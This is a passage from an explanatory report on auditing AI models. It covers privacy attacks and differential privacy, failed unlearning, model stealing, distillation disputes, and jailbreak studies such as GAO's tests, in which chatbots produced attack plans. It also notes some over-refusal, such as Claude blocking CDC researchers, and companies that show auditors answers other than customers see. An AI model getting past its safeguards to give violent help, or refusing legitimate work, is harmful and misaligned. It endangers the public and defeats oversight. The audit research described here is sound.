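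Later work with language models supports the same conclusion. A company that ran only the basic version of Banaei's test on OLMo 2 would have reported about an eighth of the leakage that the refined version found. Hayes and colleagues found that retraining can change individual verdicts, so a company can't assume that people who were safe in one version of a model will be safe in the next.

Removing the exposed people from the data may not solve the problem either, although CNIL suggests removing rare records as one remedy. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues deleted the examples that were easiest to identify from an image classifier's training data and retrained the model. Other examples, which had been safe until then, became easy to identify.

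### Limits from below and from above

An attack can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount. To show that it leaks no more than that, a company needs a guarantee that covers every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented. Differential privacy provides one by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, a differentially private training procedure M satisfies:

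Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The company usually limits how much each example can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise to hide the effect that remains. This makes the model less accurate.

The definition implies that a membership test's true positive rate is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. The table shows this limit for a test with a false positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ.

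| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

A regulator therefore learns very little from the claim that a model is "differentially private" unless the company also gives the value of ε. The EDPB lists differential privacy as one technique to look for, and CNIL asks for "acceptable levels" of it without giving a number.

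The same inequality lets a tester check a company's claim, which researchers call privacy auditing. An attack with a given true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) shows that:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

In the example of the 10,000 people, the rates of 1.1% and 0.1% give an ε of at least 2.4. A real audit would have to allow for sampling error, which is large with only five false positives. With that caveat, an attack with average accuracy close to chance would be enough to challenge a claim that ε was 1. If the attack had flagged members and non-members at the same rate, the formula would have given an ε of at least 0, which is true of every model.

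Such audits have caught mistakes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues attacked a published implementation of a private training method and showed with near certainty that it didn't provide the guarantee its creators had claimed. A mathematical proof applies to the method as described, but the software may not implement it correctly.

The guarantee also covers only the unit that the company chose to protect. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch with an ε of 2. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Someone whose details appear in a single sequence gets the full protection, but if they appear in five, the effective ε can reach 10, which is hardly any protection by the standard of the table. Google also said the model was roughly as capable as ordinary models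 from about five years earlier, which explains why companies are reluctant to train their best models this way.

Differentially private training can be useful even when its guarantee is weak. Aerni's group compared the five defences with a version of this training tuned for accuracy, whose ε was so high that the guarantee was meaningless. None of the five offered a better combination of privacy and accuracy. A regulator could reasonably count such training in a company's favour, but it would again be relying on attack results, with the same limits.

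### Has the model forgotten?

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data. If a model has memorized the data, the most reliable way to comply is to retrain it without their records, which is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those records.

Researchers often check unlearning by running a membership test on the deleted records. If the test can no longer distinguish these from records the model never trained on, they conclude that the unlearning worked. This conclusion has the same weakness as the claim of anonymity, and averages can be even more misleading here. Suppose 100 people ask for erasure. After unlearning, the model's loss on 50 of their records is lower than on any record it never trained on, and its loss on the other 50 is higher than on any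 such record. The simple loss test then has an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as if unlearning had worked for everyone. But all 100 records can still be distinguished from records the model never trained on, half because their loss is still too low and half because unlearning raised it too far.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar but less extreme result in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024). The usual checks applied one test to all the deleted examples. Tests tailored to each example detected many more of them, in both image and language models. Several unlearning methods made some deleted examples harder to detect and others easier. Unlearning could even reduce the privacy of people whose records were still in the data.

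An unlearned model may also pass a check and then recover the data after a routine change. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how this rounding affects language models that have been unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21% of the material they were supposed to have forgotten, and after heavy rounding they retained 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding removed much of the change. A regulator who tests only the unrounded model could approve an erasure that fails in the version customers use.

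### Why regulators still want the tests

The best reason to require these attacks is that a successful one can refute a claim of anonymity. If a hospital's model outputs a patient's diagnosis found only in its training data, the hospital can't argue that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. But the tester needs a negative control, because a chatbot that produces someone's work email address may have derived it from the person's name and employer. The tester should therefore also try the names of people who joined the company after training ended.

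A shared library of attacks also makes it harder for a company to choose an attack that it knows will fail. Without one, two companies could both report that their models had "passed privacy testing" when one had run a single weak test and the other had spent months on strong ones. A small company that could never have worked through the research can now at least run the same basic tests as everyone else, and a regulator can ask for an explanation if it doesn't.

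Companies may treat this minimum as all they need to do. Since the library is public, a developer can adjust a model until the library's attacks fail, without making it any safer against others. Under the EDPB's approach, regulators can examine how the company chose its data and trained the model, and can reject a claim of anonymity even if every attack failed.

For large chatbots trained on the open web, no set of failed attacks seems likely to satisfy the EDPB's condition for every person in the data. The claim that a model holds no personal data is more plausible for a small model that a company trained on carefully reduced data with a strong differential privacy guarantee. In that case, attacks serve to check the software and the assumptions. PANAME's partners plan to launch a scientific challenge soon and hold a practical workshop in early 2027.

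## Can a copy built from a model's answers stand in for the original in an audit?

Membership tests and extraction concern the data behind a model, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know how the model decides. Model stealing can help a tester find out. The tester collects the lender's decisions on many applicants and fits a surrogate to them, which is a model simple enough to inspect. If the surrogate deducts points for living in a certain district, the tester infers that the lender's model does something similar. This inference is less reliable the more the two models differ.

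### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries it can take to copy a simple model. They studied online services that let customers train a model and query it. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each decision, such as a 72% chance of repayment. In a logistic regression, a common type of model for yes-or-no decisions, the confidence p follows a simple formula:

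ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income, and each w is the weight the model gives that fact; b is a constant. The attacker chooses the x's and sees p, so each query gives one equation in the same d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. Generally, d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. If a lender's model used 20 facts, 21 queries could reveal its exact weights.

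The group copied four models on Amazon's and BigML's services, using between 650 and 4,013 queries for each. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs the group tried, although it had trained the originals itself. Hiding the confidence values meant the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

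The attackers in the paper want free predictions, private training data or a way past a spam filter, but the lender's own weights would also be about the best evidence an auditor could get. A large neural network has far too many weights to solve for from its answers, so the auditor has to train a surrogate on those answers and accept an approximation.

### Faithful or accurate

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two goals for such a copy, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, for example about who will repay a loan. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong.

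Suppose a lender's model refuses reliable borrowers from one district. A faithful surrogate, which reproduces the model's decisions, would refuse them too, while an accurate one, which correctly predicts who will repay, would approve them. Someone stealing the model to start a lending business would prefer the accurate surrogate, but an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the lender treats the district fairly.

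In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) assumed that the tester cannot query the system and has only a file of past cases, with some facts about each person, the score the system gave them, and what happened later. They used the facts about each person to train a "mimic" model to predict the score and an "outcome" model to predict what happened. Both models add up a separate contribution from each fact, such as age or number of previous offences, so a tester can subtract one model's contribution from the other's and see where the score differs from the actual outcomes.

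They tried this on four systems:

| System | What it scores | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| A formula that researchers had proposed for New York police stops | The chance that a person is carrying a weapon | The mimic recovered the formula's three weights |
| Chicago police's "Strategic Subject" score | The risk of involvement in a shooting | The mimic gave no importance to eight facts, including race and sex, that the police said they did not use |
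| Lending Club, an online lender | The risk of default | Having a mortgage in 2007–2008 raised the score by less than it raised actual defaults |
| COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts | The risk that a defendant will reoffend | Scores were higher for Black defendants, and lower for white ones, than the outcomes warranted |

The method got the first two systems right, and the researchers already had an answer to compare with for both. They had no such answer for COMPAS, and its surrogate was a poor copy, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Three other types of surrogate did no better. Adding 3,000 more people to the data only reduced the original surrogate's error from 2.0 to 1.98.

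The likely explanation is that COMPAS uses facts missing from the file. Tan and colleagues tested for this. If a missing fact affects the score and also helps predict reoffending, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and about zero for the other three systems. The COMPAS correlation is weak but clearly indicates that something is missing, and the missing facts could account for some of the racial difference. The group also points out that the outcomes themselves may be biased because of past discrimination against Black Americans.

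### Thirty people in a hundred

Even a surrogate with high fidelity can mislead an auditor about a small group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 970 of 1,000 applicants, or 97%, and 100 of the applicants belong to a minority. If all 30 disagreements concern minority applicants, the surrogate is wrong about the model's decisions for 30% of that group.

A surrogate that disagrees with the original model on 30% of minority applicants can misstate that group's approval rate by up to 30 percentage points. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 minority applicants and 90% of everyone else. If the surrogate wrongly approves 30 of the 40 minority applicants the lender refused, it will show a 90% approval rate for both groups, hiding the gap. If it instead makes 15 wrong approvals and 15 wrong refusals, the errors will cancel out and the approval rate will be right, but those 30 applicants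 would still get a false account of their own cases.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a general version of this:

surrogate's gap − original's gap = average error for group A − average error for group B

The gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's. Each wrong approval by the surrogate counts as an error of +1, each wrong refusal as −1, and each agreement with the original as 0. The error in the surrogate's gap is then group A's average error minus group B's, a formula that doesn't include overall fidelity. In the example, the average error is 0.30 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, so the surrogate's gap is off by 30 percentage points.

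The researchers also measured how much surrogates' fidelity varies between groups, using standard datasets on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. When the surrogate copied a whole model, its fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 13.5 percentage points below the average. For surrogates fitted around one person's case at a time, the shortfall was up to 21.4 points. Most of the differences were far smaller. The error in the gap depends on how much the groups' average errors differ, and that difference was no more than 4.9 points when averaged over all pairs of groups in a dataset.

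A misstatement of 30 points is therefore a worst case, though an error of 5 points could still decide whether a lender passes an audit. A tester can check for the problem by holding back some of the original's decisions and measuring the surrogate's fidelity to them separately for each group. Giving every group equal weight when fitting the surrogate narrowed the differences in some experiments but widened them in others, so it is not a reliable remedy.

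### Same answers, different reasons

Two surrogates can match every decision in a file while relying on different factors. Suppose all the renters in the file live in the north of a city and all the homeowners in the south, and the lender refuses the northerners. One surrogate may base the refusals on renting and another on the district. A tester who has only past decisions cannot tell which surrogate is right, but one who can query the lender's model can submit an application from an invented northern homeowner to help find out.

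Tan's group gave its mimic of COMPAS each defendant's race to see what the mimic would learn from it. The mimic relied on race, which shows that COMPAS scores differed between Black and white defendants whose data were otherwise similar. This result doesn't show whether COMPAS used race itself or something correlated with race that was missing from the data.

Queries can rule out many explanations of how a model works, but seldom all of them. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some neural networks respond only to a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so finding those inputs could take an astronomical number of queries. A lender's model could contain a harsh rule for some rare combination of circumstances, and a copy fitted to its answers on thousands of ordinary applications would not include that rule.

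A tester who knew every answer the network would give still couldn't work out its internal steps. In a common type of network, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing any answers. An auditor who cares only about the lender's decisions can ignore this, but it means that an explanation drawn from a surrogate is at best a good summary of the original's behaviour, not a record of how the original reached a decision.

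### Measuring the gap directly

A tester who only wants to know whether a lender approves men more often than women doesn't need a copy of the lender's model. The tester can submit the applications of randomly chosen men and women and subtract one approval rate from the other. With about 770 people of each sex, the result will be within 5 percentage points of the true gap 95% of the time. Getting within 1 point takes about 19,000 of each. These numbers hold for any model, however complicated.

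In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) examined when a tester can manage with fewer queries. Learning the model can take fewer queries than measuring the gap directly if the model is simple, has few inputs, and the tester needs a precise answer. The tester who solved for 20 weights and a constant with 21 queries, for instance, can calculate the gap for any number of applicants without further queries. Learning a complicated model well enough will usually take more queries than measuring the gap. A surrogate is still useful if the tester wants to know where the gap comes from, which a difference between two approval rates doesn't show.

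*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) describes a method meant to provide some of that explanation without copying the model. The tester submits people in pairs, each with one man and one woman. The lender reports only the difference between the two decisions: +1 if it approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer is the gap between the two groups' approval rates. If the lender approves only the man in 30 of 100 random pairs and only the woman in 10, the gap is 20 percentage points.

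The tester uses these answers to fit a "bias probe", a function that predicts the difference for any pair. The probe can show, for example, that the difference is largest among people with low incomes. It reveals less about the lender's model than a surrogate would, because an answer of 0 could mean that the lender approved both people or refused both.

After 1,000 queries, the probes generally estimated the gap more accurately than direct measurement or a surrogate, except when the surrogate method identified the exact model from a list of candidates. The researchers tested this on classifiers they had trained themselves. The method needs an interface that returns only comparisons, which a lender would have to build. An outsider who already sees individual decisions gains little from the extra secrecy, so the approach mainly suits a regulator dealing with a company worried about theft.

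### A company that recognises the audit

All of these methods assume that the company gives the tester the same answers as everyone else. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how little a company would have to falsify to pass:

answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, a company whose gap between the groups is 1 percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. A regulator could include some people whose real decisions it already knows. But if it knew the real decisions for 20 of the 400, it would have less than a 10% chance of catching at least one of the changes, even if the company couldn't tell which 20 they were. Auditing a copy built from the company's answers wouldn't prevent this, since the copy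 would learn the false answers too.

This has a precedent outside lending. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The group proposes making an audited company commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. The regulator then reads only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique that hides which ones from the company. Because the company can't target those answers, it has to falsify many more and is more likely to get caught.

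A company can also answer honestly and change its model afterwards. In an example from Yan and Zhang, an audit covers half of one group, and the company then moves the gap by up to 50 percentage points by treating the other half differently. To prevent this, Yan and Zhang design sets of queries for which the company can't change the gap without contradicting an answer it gave. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that such a set practically freezes the model, when a lender may have good reason to update it as markets change. They propose that the company declare what kind of model it plans to switch to, so that the auditor can work out which versions would keep the gap the same.

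### What journalists could conclude

Tan and colleagues used COMPAS data that the newsroom ProPublica had obtained through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's best-known finding, in *Machine Bias* (2016), didn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true because the two groups had different rates of reoffending.

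Comparing scores with outcomes can show that one group suffers more false alarms, even if nobody knows how the system works, but it can't show why. A surrogate offers an explanation, though the COMPAS surrogate's scores were typically off by 2 points out of 10.

Journalists who obtain the original model don't have to worry about whether a copy matches it. In 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. The city had given the journalists the model, and this white-box access let them change one fact about a person, such as their sex, and see exactly how the score changed. A model alone doesn't show what officials did with its scores, however.

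### Accusations of copying

AI developers routinely use the same technique, called distillation, on their own models, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

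In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory also lists the American models that each company targeted, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

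The agencies' account is mostly about millions of requests, shared subscriptions, and proxy services that hid where the requests came from. Traffic records like these can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but it takes further evidence to link the accounts to a particular company and to show that the company trained a model on the answers. The American companies hold records of what their models were asked, so outsiders can't easily check the accusation.

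Testing the suspect model could provide independent evidence. According to *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of such tests, the owner of the original model would need to identify the suspicious queries in its logs and give an auditor a set of questions. The auditor would then compare the two models' responses and calculate how unlikely the resemblance would be if its owner had trained the suspect model independently. For an open-weight model, the auditor can use the probability of every token as well as the written answers.

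That surprise is hard to judge for the same reason as in a membership test, because nobody can see how the suspect model would have behaved without the alleged copying. The web is full of text written by chatbots, and a model trained on it may resemble them even if its developer never queried one. DeepSeek gave roughly this explanation to the reviewers of its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text. The American advisory alleges that DeepSeek did use distillation to train R1.

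Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research, but they object to the scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of terms of service. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what is acceptable rather than what happened.

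The agencies' advice to American companies could make surrogates less reliable for auditors too. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the agencies recommend that companies watch for unusual query patterns and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. An auditor who sends thousands of systematic queries to build a surrogate may look much like a rival doing the same. If the company alters the answers it gives the auditor, the surrogate could accurately copy behaviour that ordinary customers never see.

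## What does one successful jailbreak by a public auditor or a reporter show?

A single answer can be enough to show that somebody can defeat a model's safeguards, whereas an auditor needs thousands of answers to build a surrogate of the model. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, published four such demonstrations, in which its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce plans for terrorist attacks.

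### How GAO ran the tests

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO used usage statistics to identify the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, a bomb attack causing mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid causing economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled the results A to D, without revealing which company each letter stands for.

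*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators opened ordinary accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. Each test would end when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised with what GAO calls common techniques, which it has not published, and got past the safeguards every time.

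Each of the four tests took less than 12 hours. At some point in each, the safeguards triggered a refusal, a deletion or an account suspension. One company suspended the undercover account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

A chatbot can write a confidently worded plan that would never work, so GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, located the suggested materials and visited some of the suggested places. They built nothing, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out with the information provided.

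The checks turned up some mistakes. One chatbot put roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Another chose a date when the venue had no event, according to Brinsa. GAO still judged that all four chatbots gave enough information to plan and carry out an attack.

### What one success can refute

If a company claims that nobody can get a bomb plan from its chatbot, one verified bomb plan from the chatbot refutes the claim. This is the main argument for demonstrations like GAO's, and it is a good one, because a regulator who has relied on such a claim needs to know that it is false, even if nobody knows how often the safeguard fails.

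A single success can also count against a weaker claim. Suppose a company says that at most 1 in 100 day-long attempts would succeed. If that is true, a tester's first attempt has at most a 1% chance of success, so a tester who succeeds on the first attempt has good reason to doubt the company's figure. If the same limit applied to all four chatbots, the chance of four successes in four independent tests would be at most 1 in 100 million.

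This reasoning works only if the tester reports the failures too. A reporter who makes 50 attempts on a chatbot with a 1% success rate has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A story that mentioned only the success would make the chatbot look much worse than it is. GAO chose the chatbots by popularity, set a stopping rule and reported all four tests, which left it little room to report only the successes.

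However, few specialists would have claimed that any chatbot was immune to jailbreaks. In December 2025, before the tests, GAO warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". The more useful finding is that the investigators needed only consumer accounts, common techniques and less than 12 hours per chatbot.

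Even so, the tests don't show that a novice could do the same. The investigators posed as novices, but they knew the common techniques, and GAO cautions that the time needed varies with the user's experience.

The tests also covered only the planning stage of an attack. The companies told GAO that they have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A company that suspends an account too late to prevent a plan might still alert the police in time to prevent an attack, but the tests could not show whether any of the four companies would have.

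The public cannot verify much of what GAO reports. When a novelist extracts three pages of a novel from a model, anyone can compare them with the book, but publishing GAO's evidence would spread the attack plans, so the agency redacted the specific results and the information about the models. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

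### One test, two success rates

The investigators succeeded in all four tests, an apparent success rate of 100%. But Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of less than 1%.

Both figures can be correct because they count different things. GAO counted whole tests and asked whether the investigators had a viable plan at the end. OpenAI, which was evaluating its own product, counted single responses. GAO's measure is better for judging the danger from a determined person, because 322 acceptable answers hardly hinder someone who also gets three harmful ones.

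Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT helps real users plan attacks. That depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and how soon they give up. OpenAI's figure would probably be even lower for ordinary conversations, since few users spend hours trying to defeat the safeguards.

One success reveals little even about how often GAO itself would succeed if it repeated the test. A test with only a 5% chance of success will succeed 5% of the time on the first try, so by the usual statistical standard a single success rules out only rates below 5%. Four successes are more informative. If the chance of success, p, was the same for all four chatbots, then four successes have a probability of at least 5% only if:

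p⁴ ≥ 0.05, so p ≥ 0.47

On that assumption, GAO's investigators could expect to succeed in at least 47% of such tests. This estimate is for one team, two scenarios and the chatbots of spring 2026. It also treats the tests as independent, although what investigators learned from one chatbot may have helped them with the next. GAO acknowledges that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the news coverage.

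### Why the tests can't identify the safest chatbot

All four safeguards failed, so the outcome can't be used to rank them. Naming the chatbots would not help much either. Suppose chatbot A had taken ten hours to jailbreak in the bomb scenario and chatbot C two hours in the grid scenario. A might have better safeguards, or companies might guard more carefully against questions about bombs. Random assignment evens out such differences over many tests, but each chatbot had only one test, in one scenario.

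The investigators also used different types of account, starting with free ones and later paying for upgrades to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it has "unique moderation policies" for paying customers in the United States, whom it reportedly considers a lower risk than free or foreign users. Grok's safeguards might therefore have been different in a test with a free account.

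### What the chatbots added

A chatbot's plan is less alarming if the person could have written it just as easily with a search engine. GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" but argues that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. If GAO is right, the time saved could matter a great deal, because an attacker who would give up after a week of research might still spend an afternoon on it.

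To measure how much time a chatbot saves, a tester would have to give the same task to people who had only a search engine. Suppose 70 of 100 people with a chatbot produced a viable plan, and 60 of 100 similar people without one did too. The chatbot would then account for about 10 of the 70 successes, but a tester who observed only the first group would report all 70. GAO's summary of its method describes no comparison group, so "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate.

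If people can already get the same help from a downloadable model without safeguards, defeating the safeguards on ChatGPT adds little to what they can do.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse to help when a conversation suggests an illicit purpose, even with facts they could properly give to someone else. By that standard, a chatbot that helps someone who appears to be planning an attack has failed, even if every fact it gives is publicly available. Whether that failure makes an attack more likely is a separate question that only a comparison can answer.

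ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that users in Yemen tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with Anthropic's model. These cases show that people seek such help, but not what the gunmen would have managed without it.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test that produced rates as well as examples. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

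The researchers collected 720 responses, an average of 72 per chatbot, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. It reports that Claude refused 68% of requests, while Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange. (AI CERTs counts nine scenarios and the other article 18, perhaps because the researchers posed as both American and Irish teenagers.)

The count of eight out of ten doesn't show how often each chatbot refused. The two exceptions, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, were the ones that refused most of the time, so the dividing line seems to have been a refusal rate of about half. Claude counted as an exception even though it did not refuse 32% of requests, or about 23 out of 72.

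The group used enough prompts to estimate how often each chatbot helped, which GAO could not do. But the rates apply to prompts that researchers had written to resemble a dangerous teenager's, and other prompts could give very different results. A few months later, GAO's prewritten prompts failed on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which the group had also tested. The companies may have improved their safeguards in the meantime, or GAO's prompts may have been easier to recognise.

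The group also called the chatbot Character.AI "uniquely unsafe", according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026). It had found seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged violence, and none for the others. Seven cases are enough to show that Character.AI can do this, but they are weaker evidence that only Character.AI does it, because a chatbot that encouraged violence in 2% of its responses would still have a 23% chance of showing no such case in 72 responses. The researchers also doubted that Claude would do as well in a new test, because Anthropic had since rolled back a longstanding safety pledge.

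Neither test shows what stricter safeguards would cost. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 models with questions about biological weapons and had success rates of between 8% and 88%. The same article mentions that Claude had blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. A tester who sends only dangerous requests will never discover such mistakes, and a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. (Whether rates like Cisco's can rank models depends on which attacks the testers use and how they grade the answers.)

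### From four tests to a headline

Some news outlets described GAO's result accurately in a few words. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) names the four chatbots and makes clear that this was a test. Dille wrote that the guardrails had failed to stop federal investigators, so readers know who was trying to get past them.

CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) had a more misleading headline, which added that the platforms had planned the attack "when asked to". All four chatbots refused at first, and the investigators succeeded only after hours of trying to get round the safeguards. A reader of the headline could easily conclude that a simple request works almost every time.

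The title of Gliha and Freeman (2026), *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, generalizes from the four products GAO tested to generative AI as a whole, though "can" is accurate for a demonstration that something is possible. The headline about the campaigners' test went further, with a prediction that most chatbots "will help users plan violent attacks". The researchers had found that most of the chatbots they tried helped a fictional 13-year-old at least about half the time.

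Reporters also had to decide whether to write that the safeguards had failed. The Stochastic Parrot, which compared 11 outlets, notes that GAO's written report describes safeguards that activated before investigators circumvented them. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". Both descriptions are fair, since a chatbot that refuses at first and later provides the plan has not protected anyone. But a reporter who quotes only "failed" leaves out that GAO tested each company once.

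Politicians can overstate the result too. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold a hearing on AI risks. According to Mascaro, she said that unless Congress acts, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. Her forecast may turn out to be true, but it depends on how many people will try and how much a chatbot will help them, and GAO measured neither.

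### After the tests

Google told GAO the tests had used earlier versions of its models, and all four companies said they had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards. GAO published the results about half a year after the tests, so the results may not apply to the chatbots people were using by then.

The companies' assurances don't show that the problem has gone away. If GAO sent its old prompts again and got only refusals, it would learn only that those prompts no longer worked, and a company could achieve that by blocking those specific prompts. Outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly because GAO has kept its techniques secret, and they may face legal risks that a government auditor does not. GAO could learn more by giving its investigators another 24 hours with each new model and letting them improvise again.

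## Can attack success rates rank systems or certify them as safe?

GAO tested each chatbot only once, which is not enough to estimate how often its safeguards fail. Testers who want such an estimate usually run hundreds or thousands of attacks and report an attack success rate. They draw up a list of attack goals, each a harmful request such as help building a phishing website. The rate is the share of goals on which a grader decides the attack succeeded.

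In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a gap in attack success rates, such as 65% for one chatbot and 40% for another, often doesn't justify concluding that the chatbot with the higher rate is less safe. They wrote the paper at Microsoft, which sells AI systems and so has an interest in how people rate them, but most of the argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

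### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova's group compares an attack success rate with a survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug live for three years, doctors treat the 65% as an estimate of how future patients will do. An attack success rate likewise estimates the chance that attacks of some kind will succeed. That chance depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions (such as the number of tries and the system's settings) and the definition of success. A tester who changes any of these is estimating a different chance, even though the system is the same.

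A fair comparison of two attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. For example, a drug isn't better just because its two-year survival rate is higher than another drug's three-year rate. Measurement validity means that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to measure, which it won't if the tester uses the wrong requests or an unreliable grader.

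### The best of 392 responses

The group's main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tried a new jailbreak on a version of Meta's Llama 2. They reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established method. But they collected 392 responses to each request with the new method and picked the most promising one for grading, while they collected only one response to each request with the established method.

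As with extraction, repeated tries make a success much more likely. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The same method could therefore score 98% if a single success in 392 tries is enough, or 1% if each try is scored separately.

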